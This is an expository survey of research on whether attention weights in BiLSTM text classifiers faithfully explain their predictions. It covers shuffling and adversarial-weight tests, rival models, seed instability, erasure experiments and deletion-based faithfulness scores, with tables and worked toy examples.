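*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a minimal model in which trainable values are multiplied by softmax weights and the two are trained together. Training concentrates the weights on a few positions, even when many flatter distributions would give the same predictions. If BiLSTM classifiers behave similarly, a spike on a single word may be a by-product of the training method and unnecessary for the task.

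Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, find that a simple text classifier with a linear output learns to concentrate its attention on the words that distinguish the classes. Wu and colleagues caution that this result may not hold for arbitrary datasets. It often does not hold for recurrent networks.

### Spikes on punctuation

Mohankumar and colleagues added up the attention each part of speech received across their test sets. In the Quora task, the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

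| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention | Share of attention after training for dissimilar hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |

They suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. A full stop would be a convenient place for such a summary in a network that reads from left to right, because the sentence has just ended. The last column supports this, since punctuation lost most of its attention once training penalised similar hidden states, though it still kept more than its share on Amazon. Yelp and Amazon also have conicities of 0.53 and 0.50, well below those of SST and IMDB, so they are not extreme cases of similarity.

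These totals do not show how often a single punctuation mark dominates a text. A 100-token Yelp review would have about 11 punctuation marks, and if they shared 28.6% of the attention equally, each would get only 2.6%. A heavily highlighted full stop also does not prove that the heat map is unfaithful, since the hidden state at that position may carry the sentiment.

### Attention that stays uniform

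Attention can also fail in the opposite way, by giving every word the same weight, and this is easier to miss. Tutek and Šnajder at first found that no change to the attention weights of their dot-product classifiers affected the F1 score. Attention had converged to uniform weights every time, so shuffling them changed nothing. Without looking at the weights, they might have concluded that the classifier was robust to changes in attention.

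After what they call exhaustive experimenting, they found only one remedy that worked, drawing the initial entries of q from a standard normal distribution. PyTorch, the software library they used, draws them from a much narrower range by default, with a standard deviation of 0.033 instead of 1 for hidden states of 300 numbers. If the entries of a hidden state are typically about 0.3 in size, the initial attention scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 under the default and 0.3 after the change. A score gap of 0.01 changes the ratio of two weights by only 1%.

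Tutek and Šnajder suspect that these small initial values made the weights indistinguishable from uniform ones. That does not fully explain why training failed to enlarge q later. One plausible reason is that a BiLSTM under even attention learns to encode the label in every hidden state, which, as in classifier A, leaves almost no signal for training the attention layer.

A display that subtracts the smallest weight before scaling disguises this failure, and its darkest word is then close to arbitrary.

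### Training the same classifier again

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the training texts. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM with eight seeds to see how much attention varies normally before judging deliberately altered weights. For each test text, they plotted the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original model's attention and that of any reseeded model.

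On SST the weights were surprisingly stable, even by this worst-case measure. On Diabetes, the attention on texts without the diagnosis was "relatively arbitrary". The difference between the classes makes sense, because a diabetic patient's summary tends to contain a few words that indicate the disease, while no particular words indicate its absence. The arbitrary attention affects most of the Diabetes heat maps, since 80% of the test texts are negative.

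Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models to copy the original model's output probabilities without constraining their attention. The average divergence from the original attention was 0.043 on IMDB, 0.056 on Anemia, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on Diabetes. These are all far below the maximum possible value of 0.693, so typical differences are probably much smaller than the largest ones.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, report less reassuring results with ten seeds per model. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds, while the accuracy of their BiLSTMs had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. They measured overlap with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. If the 40% to 60% figures are Jaccard distances,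 only 25% to 43% of the words in each list were missing from the other. Diabetes was again the least stable dataset, and SST was among the most stable.

Madhyastha and Jain saw similar instability in gradient scores and in LIME, so switching to another explanation method doesn't remove it. LIME can also give different answers for the same model because it makes random alterations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this kind of variation, within one method, from differences between equally good models. Attention weights have no variation of the first kind, because once training is over and dropout (the random switching-off of units) is disabled, a model always gives the same text the same weights.

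### Seeds in later models

Newer studies of random seeds mostly use fine-tuned transformers and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the layers and divides it among the words. They show that the problem persists in newer models, though they do not measure the attention weights of a BiLSTM.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, with 200 random seeds to separate news from opinion articles. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. For two short news texts, the correlations between explanations from different seeds were only 0.15 and 0.39, and keeping only the models with the closest accuracies made little difference. In one article, the explanations from two seeds highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the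 explanation from a third highlighted nouns such as "parties" and "government". All three models gave the right label, and a reader who saw only the third explanation would probably have found it convincing.

Explanations also seem to vary more when more of the model is trained. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layers on top of a frozen CamemBERT. They took the seven most relevant words from each of 100 explanations of a 51-word text. With the frozen model, only ten different words ever appeared in the top seven, while with full fine-tuning most words in the text appeared there at least once.

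Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that the stability of explanations across training runs depends most on the task, less on the class and least on word order. They measured stability as the average correlation of each explanation with the mean of the others. It was close to 1 when a single first name determined the label, but about 0.7 for a class defined by that name's absence. This fits the pattern on Diabetes. On real texts, explanations were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion. They attribute this to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary, although the two tasks also differed in language, text length and accuracy.

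The 0.7 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.15 and 0.39, because it is the correlation between one explanation and the mean of many others, while they are correlations between two single explanations. If every explanation is a common pattern plus independent noise, the first kind of correlation is roughly the square root of the second. The two news texts would then score about 0.39 and 0.63 on the newer measure.

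### What agreement between runs shows

When two runs highlight different words, at least one of the heat maps may be misleading, but both could also be faithful. In "superb acting, superb script, superb music", one classifier may rely on the first "superb" and another on the last. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared models of similar accuracy using four explanation methods and concluded that they may rely on different features. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well.)

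Agreement between training runs doesn't show that the highlighted word drives the label. If ten runs highlight the same word, the highlight probably comes from the data and the architecture rather than the random seed. But all ten could be highlighting a full stop whose weight hardly affects the label, as classifier A did with "a dull film."

Retraining only the attention layer, on top of a fixed BiLSTM and a fixed output layer, keeps the per-position scores the same, so new highlights can't come from new information in the hidden states. If several attention layers trained this way give nearly the same outputs with different highlights, the highlights depend on where training started and provide little information about the rest of the model.

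How much stability matters depends on the claim. Someone who uses heat maps to argue that the word "crashes" makes game reviews negative needs to find the same pattern in other training runs. Explaining why one deployed classifier rejected one comment doesn't require other runs, but it does require testing that classifier directly.

### Measuring concentration and stability

The usual measure of concentration is entropy:

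H = −(α_1 ln α_1 + … + α_T ln α_T)

The entropy H of the attention weights is 0 when one position has all the attention and ln T when all T positions have equal weight. Dividing H by ln T makes texts of different lengths comparable, and exp(H) can be read as the effective number of attended positions. For "dull plot but superb acting", H is 1.35, which is 84% of the maximum and equivalent to attending equally to 3.9 of the 5 words. If H / ln T is close to 1 on almost every text, the attention layer has collapsed to nearly uniform weights.

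Reports of entropy should also give the largest weight, because many small weights can keep entropy high even when attention spikes on one word. In the 20-word text with a gap of 3, one word has 51% of the attention, but the effective number of words based on entropy is still 8.4. Tarzanagh and colleagues instead use 1 / (α_1² + … + α_T²), which gives 3.6 for the same text because squaring increases the influence of the large weights.

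To compare seeds, Bogaert and colleagues keep only models whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and only texts that all these models label the same way. This prevents a change of label from being mistaken for a change of explanation. It also excludes many of the hard texts, so the classifier's heat maps may look more stable than they are in general.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can then be averaged over all pairs of runs, 28 pairs for eight runs. It needs the overlap of the top words beside it. Suppose two runs highlight different words in a 20-word text, each with the same gap over the rest:

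| Score gap in both runs | Weight of each run's top word | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.58 |

The top word differs between runs in every row, but the divergence is almost zero when the weights are nearly even. Overlap has the opposite weakness, since it counts a swap between two negligible words the same as a swap between two spikes.

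Overlap is better measured on a fixed number of words, such as the top three or five, than on a percentage. Madhyastha and Jain compared the top 20%, which is about 4 words in an SST sentence but 372 in an average Diabetes summary, where most of them may have almost no weight. Two random selections of a fifth of the words have a Jaccard distance of about 0.89, not 1, because some words overlap by chance. Results should be reported separately for each label, because combining a stable class with an unstable one can make the instability hard to see.

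Stability can also be tested on a single model by making an edit that should not matter, such as replacing "film" with "movie" or deleting the final full stop. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) criticises existing stability measures for image classifiers because they include cases where the edit changed the prediction. The same objection applies to text. If the label changes, or the probability changes a lot, the edit did matter for this classifier, and the highlights ought to change.

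Deleting a word needs one more correction, because softmax redistributes the deleted word's weight among the rest. In classifier A, the full stop had a weight of 0.85 and "dull" had 0.08. Without the full stop, the weight on "dull" would rise to 0.08 / 0.15 = 0.53 even if no attention score had changed. The correction is to drop the deleted word from the old weights, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and compare the new weights with these. Any remaining difference comes from changed attention scores, and in a BiLSTM, deleting one word can change the scores at every position.

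## Changing the attention weights and holding the text fixed

Anyone with access to a trained classifier can change its attention weights while keeping the text fixed. The BiLSTM runs once and the hidden states stay the same, but the last layer receives a different weighted sum of them. If very different weights barely change the output, the original weights can hardly be the reason for the label. Jain and Wallace based much of their case against heat maps on tests like this.

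### Shuffling the weights

In their simplest test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words of each test text, computed the new output and measured its total variation distance from the old one. They repeated this 100 times per text and took the median distance.

One of their examples is a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The heat map highlights "waste", and the classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the attention weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. On the logit scale, that is a shift of 0.5 if the probability rises or 0.9 if it falls, and flipping the label would take a shift of 4.6.

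Jain and Wallace published density plots without percentages, so it is hard to say how common such reviews are. They plotted each text's median change against its largest attention weight and reported many texts with a large top weight and almost no change. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the shuffles and found only small changes in single-text tasks, even where the top weight was between 0.75 and 1. The changes were much larger in tasks with two texts.

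A small median change is surprising only if one position has nearly all the attention. Shuffling the weights then almost always moves that large weight to another word, so the median is roughly the effect of attending to a typical position instead. If the weights are nearly even, shuffling them changes little. When the classifier is confident, a large change in the logit can also appear as a small change in probability. For example, moving the logit from −5 to −3 raises the probability only from 0.007 to 0.047.

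The clear exception was the positive class of the Diabetes task, where shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace also attributed this to the few words that reveal the diagnosis.

### Searching for different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace then looked for the most misleading weights they could find. For a single alternative α′, the problem is to

maximise JSD(α′, α) while keeping the total variation distance between the outputs at or below 0.01

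Jain and Wallace searched for several alternatives at once and also rewarded differences among them. An optimiser adjusted the weights directly, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit, and they recorded the largest divergence among the alternatives that stayed within it. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to other words, including "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible.

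For many texts, the search came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. A large top weight made this only slightly harder. The Diabetes results again differed by class, with low divergences for positive cases and high ones for negative cases.

The per-position scores explain both outcomes. Of the two invented classifiers that read "a dull film.", classifier A gave the full stop 85% of the attention, but all its scores were close together. Moving all the attention to "film" therefore changes A's output by less than 0.01, while the divergence between the old and new weights is 0.59. Classifier B gave 60% of its attention to "dull", the only position with a strongly negative score. Any weights that keep B's output within 0.01 of the original must leave between 56% and 64% of the attention on "dull", so the search fails, as it does for positive Diabetes cases.

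The toy review "dull plot but superb acting" behaves differently from both. Putting 49% of the attention on "acting", 51% on "but" and none on "superb" gives the same logit, 0.724, with a divergence of 0.41. Yet the weights matter in this review, because swapping those of "dull" and "superb" flips the label. Finding different weights that give the same output therefore doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the weights.

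In a two-label classifier with a linear last layer, the logit is an attention-weighted average of the scores at each position. Unless all the scores are equal, some are above the logit and some below. A long text usually has positions on both sides that received little attention, and splitting all the attention between one from each side in the right proportion reproduces the logit exactly. I therefore expect the search to find alternative weights for most long texts, unless the evidence is concentrated in a few positions. The shuffles are better evidence that the label depends little on the weights.

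Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a text can have several adequate explanations. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes a similar point about film reviews, where strong attention to any one of several favourable passages may be enough for a favourable label. The paper says this may be harmless, but notes that it rules out explanations of the form "with other weights, the prediction would have been different".

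### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with other importance measures, but they had two objections to the shuffles and the search.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that the attention layer, which computes the weights, was trained together with the BiLSTM and the last layer, so each depends on how the others work. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with new ones chosen separately for each text. They did not show that a single attention layer could produce those new weights across a whole dataset.

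Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may provide one of several possible explanations, so finding a second doesn't refute the first. They add that a two-label classifier reduces the 179 positions in an average IMDB review to one number, so many different sets of weights can give the same result.

Both objections are strong against the search but weaker against the shuffles. Someone who takes a highlight as the reason for a label is also making a claim about what would happen if the weight were elsewhere, and testing that claim requires weights that the attention layer did not produce. The second objection also depends on the alternatives being real explanations. That is plausible for "superb acting, superb script, superb music", where attention could settle on any "superb". But in classifier A, the output is nearly the same wherever the attention goes, so the alternatives are not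 competing reasons.

### Classifiers trained with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests. In the first, they checked whether a task needs attention by training the same BiLSTM classifier with every attention weight fixed at 1/T.

| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
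| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, learned attention raises the F1 score by 0.004 over uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter write of such datasets that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both news datasets from their later tests and kept SST as a borderline case. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) similarly argues that if a model can do without its attention layer, the layer is unlikely to explain anything.

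This goes a little too far. The baseline is a new classifier that learned to work without attention, and a classifier trained with attention may still depend on it. Vashishth and colleagues measured the two effects separately:

| Dataset | Accuracy change, uniform weights in training and testing | Accuracy change, uniform weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|
| SST | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| IMDB | −0.8 | −6.3 |
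| AG News | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Yelp | −0.5 | −6.3 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a classifier can do the task almost as well without attention, but one that has already learned to use attention depends on it. Only the right-hand column is relevant to the heat maps of an existing classifier.

Even in that column, some of the 6.3 points may come from giving the last layer weighted sums unlike any it was trained on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar effect in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream.

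### Rival models trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models. A rival has the same architecture as the original classifier, and training rewards it for copying the original's outputs while attending to different positions. Its loss on each text is

TVD(y_rival, y_original) − λ · KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)

A larger λ pushes the attention weights more strongly to differ from the original weights. One set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for every text.

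For each dataset, the table shows the rival with the best F1 among those whose attention diverged by more than 0.4 on average. The second column is for λ = 0, where the model only has to copy the outputs.

| Dataset | Output distance, copying only | Output distance, rival | Attention divergence, rival | F1, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.942 |
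| SST | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.823 |
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.906 |

So the same architecture can reach nearly the same outputs with quite different highlights, adding almost no error beyond what copying a model normally introduces. How far the attention can diverge before performance drops depends on the dataset. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.888 at a divergence of 0.691, which is nearly the maximum, but on Diabetes it had already fallen to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. The positive cases in Diabetes were the hardest to imitate with different attention.

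Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but argue that the text-by-text search makes this look much easier than it is. In their example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained rival still spread it over several words with weights above 0.1. The original model and both alternatives gave a probability above 0.998.

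The rival test also has a weakness, because training changes the BiLSTM as well as the attention layer. The rival may store its information at other positions and use the hidden states it highlights, so both heat maps could be faithful, as they could be for two ordinary training runs. The test shows that a classifier's outputs do not determine its highlights, which matters to anyone who treats a heat map as a fact about the task. It provides little evidence about whether the original classifier depends on its own attention weights.

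### Attention weights as guides for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most favourable evidence for attention comes from reusing the weights in another network. They replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, so that no hidden state contains anything about neighbouring words. They then imposed a fixed set of weights on every text, in training as well as testing, and compared four sources for these weights:

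| Source of the weights | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 | SST F1 | IMDB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network scored higher with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even beat the BiLSTM trained with uniform weights, by 0.753 to 0.706 on Diabetes. The rival's weights mostly worked poorly, and on SST and IMDB they did much worse than uniform weights. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the large share of positive cases and to a handful of indicative words that the rival could not easily avoid.

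These results show that the learned weights are not arbitrary, since they tend to fall on words that are informative by themselves. But Wiegreffe and Pinter describe what the weights capture as a measure of word importance that is "not model-dependent". This limits the results, because faithfulness concerns what one particular model uses. A BiLSTM could highlight "dull" and "superb" in every review and still copy the sentiment into all its hidden states. Its weights would then be excellent guides, even though its own output hardly depended on them.

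The comparison with the rival is also somewhat uneven. Training pushed the rival's attention away from the words that the original attended to, which were mostly the useful ones. The rival could compensate by moving information between hidden states, but the context-free network cannot read that information. The BiLSTM's attention weights may also give the context-free network more than word importance, because they depend on the whole text. On IMDB, the context-free network guided by these weights reached 0.905 without seeing any context directly, about the same as the BiLSTM's 0.902.

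### What each side established

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that for many texts the classifier's output barely changes when the large attention weights are moved to other words, so a heat map alone is not good evidence for what produced a label. Their search for alternative weights is weaker evidence, since it can succeed even where the weights matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that whether the weights matter depends on the dataset, and that learned weights contain information about words. They also found that it is harder to find one consistent alternative way of weighting words across all texts than a separate alternative for each text.

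They also concede the main point about faithfulness, writing that attention analysis does not explain how a model gets from input to output if the model can produce many different sets of weights for the same prediction. They think heat maps may still be useful as plausible explanations, though only people can judge their plausibility.

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (2020) goes further and argues from the philosophy of science that attention cannot provide causal explanations. As Bastings and Filippova summarise the argument, a causal explanation requires changing one variable while leaving the others alone, and neural networks don't allow this for attention. That seems too strong for a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, because replacing the weights leaves every hidden state unchanged and affects only the later computations. This does isolate the effect of the attention weights,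 though not the effect of the words themselves.

### Erasing weights in order

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the last layer, and ignored the original words. To erase a hidden state, they set its weight to 0, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and recomputed the output.

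With a linear last layer, the effect of erasing position t follows from the per-position scores:

z − z′ = α_t (s_t − z) / (1 − α_t)

In the toy review, erasing "superb" lowers the logit from 0.724 to −0.98 and flips the label. Erasing the full stop in classifier A changes the logit by only 0.006, although it removes 85% of the attention.

Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to assign Yahoo Answers questions to ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews on five- or ten-point scales. Some of the classifiers were hierarchical networks like Yang and colleagues', in which the last attention layer weights sentences. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label flipped when Serrano and Smith erased the most attended sentence, compared with erasing a random other sentence.

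| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips it | Only the random sentence flips it | Either one flips it | Neither flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Erasing the top sentence's weight usually affected the output more than erasing the random sentence's weight, so the weights give some indication of a sentence's effect. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were close. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the label. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these networks typically divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer. Even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

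Redundancy probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to determine the label. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the label flipped. If attention ranks importance well, the label should flip after few erasures.

They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking and two gradient-based rankings. The first gradient ranking orders items by how fast the predicted label's probability rises as the item's attention weight increases. With two labels and a linear last layer, this is the order of the per-position scores, counted towards the predicted label. The second orders items by this gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

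Erasing weights in order of attention usually flipped the label in fewer erasures than erasing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient often took fewer than ranking by attention. The gradient ranking took fewer for more than half of the texts in 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (the part, such as a BiLSTM, that mixes information between positions). In all 16, the gradient ranking took fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

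One reason, which the toy review shows, is that the attention ranking mixes evidence for the label with evidence against it, so some erasures undo others. Erasing "superb" lowers the logit to −0.98, but then erasing "dull", the next most attended word, raises it to 0.32.

In 14 of the 24 models, including those without an encoder, erasing the single item with the largest gradient flipped the label less often than erasing the one with the largest attention weight. Ranking items by the product of gradient and weight did better than ranking them by attention alone in all 24 models. This fits the formula above, where both the weight and the score matter.

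With every ranking, it often took many erasures to change the label. For some combinations of model and ranking, at least half the texts kept their label until nearly every item was gone. These figures exclude texts whose label never changed, even after Serrano and Smith had erased everything and given the last layer a vector of zeros. When a network attends to hundreds of words, an explanation that includes most of them is of little use to a reader, even if it is accurate.

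### Recurrent, convolutional and context-free encoders

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence across positions. They compared these encoders with convolutional ones, which mix each item only with its near neighbours, and with models that had no encoder before the tested attention layer. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed after they erased the most attended item. "Flat" models have one attention layer over all the words.

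| Model | Dataset | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Yahoo Answers | 9.3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Flat | IMDB | 14.6 | 17.5 | 27.9 |
| Flat | Amazon | 7.9 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| Flat | Yelp | 8.3 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Hierarchical | Yahoo Answers | 9.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 |
| Hierarchical | IMDB | 14.4 | 18.1 | 41.4 |
| Hierarchical | Amazon | 10.3 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| Hierarchical | Yelp | 10.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 |

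On the review datasets, the item with the highest attention weight matters more when the encoder mixes less information between items. Erasing items one after another showed this more clearly. Flat convolutional models changed their label much sooner than flat recurrent ones, and models without an encoder changed it sooner still. In the models without an encoder, ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This agrees with the mathematical account of BiLSTMs.

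Some of the difference may arise because the models without an encoder make decisions that Serrano and Smith describe as more brittle. These models were less accurate on every review dataset (45.4% on IMDB, against 49.1% for the flat models), and random erasures also flipped their labels more easily. When a model can barely separate a rating of 8 from a rating of 9, almost any change may flip the label, so a flip is weaker evidence that the erased word drove the decision.

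### AtteFa and its synthetic check

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the rival-model test into a single number called AtteFa, for "attention faithfulness". They removed the adjustable λ by scaling both parts of the loss to run from 0 to 1 and giving them equal importance. After training one rival, they compute

AtteFa = min(1, (TVD / 0.5) / (JSD / 0.693))

TVD is the average difference in output between the rival and the original, and JSD is the average divergence between their attention weights. Amini and Kosseim use only one of the two label probabilities, so their TVD cannot exceed 0.5. A score near 0 means the rival's outputs matched the original's despite very different attention. A high score means changing the attention also changed the outputs.

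They checked the measure on artificial texts of 50 to 100 words. In each text, a chosen number of words were positive or negative to match the label, and every other word was "something". With fewer informative words, attention should have fewer words to focus on, and AtteFa should rise.

| Informative words per text | AtteFa, context-free network | AtteFa, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
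| 2 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| A quarter of the text | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| All | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

In the BiLSTM test with one informative word per text, the rival's attention diverged as much as possible from the original's, so the two models attended to entirely different positions. Because only one position in each text held any evidence, at least one model gave it practically no attention. Yet both were accurate, with an F1 of 0.974 for the original and 0.947 for the rival. A heat map from one of them would have highlighted the word "something" instead of the informative word.

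The scores for the context-free network are harder to interpret. With one to ten informative words, every rival had an F1 of either 0 or 0.66, about what a model gets by giving all texts the same label. This happens because training favors a useless rival over a perfect copy of the original. A rival that puts all its attention on "something" has the same weighted sum for every text, so its output is constant. If that output is 0.5 and the original's is always close to 0 or 1, the scaled loss is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A perfect copy with unchanged attention has a higher loss, 0. The constant-output rival has an AtteFa of about 0.5, which is probably why the score is the same for 2, 5 and 10 informative words.

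On the six real datasets, AtteFa was between 0.19 and 0.44 for the context-free network and between 0.01 and 0.12 for the BiLSTM. This difference between the encoders is consistent with Serrano and Smith's results, but the individual values are less reliable. On Diabetes, the BiLSTM scored only 0.04, and its rival kept an F1 of 0.729 at maximum divergence, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's rivals fell to 0.645 at the same divergence. Amini and Kosseim attribute the discrepancy mainly to their failure to reproduce the original Diabetes classifier. Their version had an F1 of 0.733. Averaging over both labels also obscures the results for positive cases, which are the most likely to depend on their attention weights.

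### The weight and the word

All these interventions take effect after the BiLSTM has read the text, so they can show whether the output depends on a particular weighting of the hidden states, but not whether it depends on a particular word. In classifier A, the weights hardly matter, but "dull" may still be the reason for the label. Conversely, if the hidden state at "film" carries the information about "dull", erasing the weight on "film" may flip the label even though replacing "film" with "movie" would not.

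A small weight also doesn't prove that a word is unimportant. According to Bastings and Filippova, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be trained to give little attention to words it demonstrably relies on.

Researchers have also intervened on attention in transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the 2019 critiques with helping to move researchers from looking at attention patterns to disabling the attention heads (parallel attention units) that produce them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the explanatory value of attention as still contested. It extends the tests to language models and checks that an intervention changed the attention before looking for a change in behaviour. The same check is worth making on a BiLSTM classifier. But changing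 the weights leaves the text the same, so finding out whether "dull" made the review negative requires removing the word and running the whole classifier again.

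## Removing or replacing words and running the classifier again

Deleting "dull" from "a dull film." does more than setting its attention weight to zero, because it also removes the information about "dull" that the BiLSTM had copied into the other hidden states. The BiLSTM then reads "a film." and computes new hidden states, new attention weights and a new output. Suppose classifier A's logit is 0.20 for that shortened text and −2.20 for "a dull film" without its full stop:

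| Change | Logit | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.30 | 0.909 |
| Weight on the full stop set to zero | −2.29 | 0.908 |
| Weight on "dull" set to zero | −2.29 | 0.908 |
| Full stop deleted from the text | −2.20 | 0.900 |
| "Dull" deleted from the text | 0.20 | 0.450 |

Only the last deletion flips the label, and neither change to the weights does. The label depends on "dull", even though the heat map highlights the full stop.

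### Deletion scores and matched controls

Let p(x) be the probability of the label that the classifier predicts for the full text x. The leave-one-out effect of the word at position t is the drop in this probability when the word is missing:

leave-one-out effect = p(x) − p(x without t)

A positive value means the word supported the label, and a negative value means the word worked against it. Jain and Wallace instead use the total variation distance between the two outputs, which has no sign.

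Most heat maps highlight several words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, test the whole set r of highlighted words with two scores:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the highlighted words drive the label, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a high score means the words were not sufficient.

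Suppose a classifier gives "superb Danish thriller about a missing painter" a 0.94 probability of being positive, and the heat map highlights only "superb". The probability is 0.71 without "superb" and 0.90 for "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.94 − 0.71 = 0.23, and sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04.

The 0.23 drop from removing "superb" is hard to interpret without knowing how much the probability changes when other words are removed. A matched control, an unhighlighted word of similar frequency, word class and position, provides the comparison. "Danish" is suitable here if the two adjectives are about equally common in the training data. If the probability without "Danish" is 0.92, the control effect is 0.02, and most of the drop is specific to "superb". If it is 0.73, removing either adjective lowers the probability by nearly the same amount, and the highlight does little to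 identify which word drives the label.

DeYoung and colleagues used a looser control, random scores for the words. Their classifier passed the text through BERT, a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by each measure and averaged the results:

| Task | Comprehensiveness: attention | Gradient | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: attention | Random |
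|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

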